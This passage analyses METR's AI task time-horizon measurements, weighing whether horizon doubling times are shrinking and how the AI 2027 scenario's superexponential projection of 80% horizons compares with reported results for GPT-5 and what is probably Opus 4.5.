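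If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. METR's data can't determine this percentage precisely enough to distinguish between nearby values. At 5% per doubling, the doubling time would have shortened by about a quarter over the six doublings from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6. But the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon alone changes the estimated doubling time over that period by about as much.

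Forecasts of strong acceleration are easier to test, because they can soon be proved wrong. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, included a faster-than-exponential curve for 80% horizons but also gave some probability to plain exponential growth. That August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called it strong evidence against the curve, which predicted a horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and could not see any AI reaching even eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

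The commenter was right about that curve. In the discussion of Moss's analysis, Kwa gives METR's 80% horizon as 42 minutes for what is probably Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. That is about two and a half doublings short of four hours. Different success curves can change a strong AI's 80% horizon by a factor of two, which is too little to close the gap. But a curve with milder acceleration would have predicted a horizon much closer to 42 minutes, so the result does little to rule out milder acceleration.
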